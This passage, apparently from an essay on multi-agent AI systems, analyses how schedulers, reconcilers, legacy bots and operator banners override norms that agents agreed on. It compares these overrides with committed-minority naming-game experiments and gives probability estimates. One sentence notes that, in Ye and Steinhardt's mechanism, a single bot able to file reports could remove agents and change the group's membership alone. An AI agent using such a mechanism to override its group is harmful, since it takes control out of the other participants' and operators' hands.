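Schedulers and reconcilers can override a norm without persuading any agent. One bot makes up 4.2% of a group of 24 and 0.04% of a group of 2,400, so a larger group dilutes its influence. But a reconciler that runs every three minutes restores the old timeout just as quickly in either group, even if every agent still supports the new one. Some bots that look like ordinary members can also override the group without persuading it. In Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism, a single report was enough to remove an agent, so a bot able to file reports could have changed the group's membership on its own.

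Operators can tell which kind of program they are dealing with by asking whether the norm would hold if every agent ignored the program. If it would, the program has no more power than any other participant, and the experiments on committed minorities are relevant. If the norm would still fail, those experiments are not relevant, and somebody has to change the program or the agreement.

The naming game also differs from most negotiated norms. Its players cannot discuss the words or tell which partners are bots. Agents on a server can see an account's name and agree to disregard that account, which should make their norms sturdier. But everyone in the naming game gains by matching, while a norm about waiting one's turn requires agents to give something up. Even a single bot that jumps the queue may tempt others to do the same.

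### Changing the system or changing expectations

Some overrides change what the system does but not how the agents regard one another. If a scheduler rejects a 400-second slot and the agents know about its 300-second limit, they have no reason to think less of one another. Their agreement has no effect for now, but they can return to it as soon as someone raises the limit.

Other overrides change what agents believe is normal. A legacy bot that posts in the old format gives each agent that reads its posts another example of that format. Agents that see enough of these examples may stop expecting their peers to use the new format, so fewer of them follow the norm even though the system still allows it.

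The two effects combine when agents mistake a program's work for their peers' behavior. When the reconciler runs every three minutes and one agent reapplies the agreed timeout every ten, another agent that checks the setting at random moments will find the old value 85% of the time. If it makes five well-spaced checks, it has a 97% chance of finding the old value in at least three of them. An agent in a naming game with two bots among 24 has less than a 1% chance of meeting a bot in at least three of five interactions. If agents treat the setting as evidence of what their peers are doing, one reconciler can influence them far more than two stubborn bots.

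A log that names the reconciler, like Strimzi's, would prevent this misunderstanding even before anyone corrects the timeout.

Reminders from an operator are harder to classify because they change no settings but carry more authority than a peer's message. The AI Village's outdated banner may have prompted the agents' second election, although the timeline does not establish this. If it did, a single line of text changed the group's behavior without blocking any of the agents' actions.
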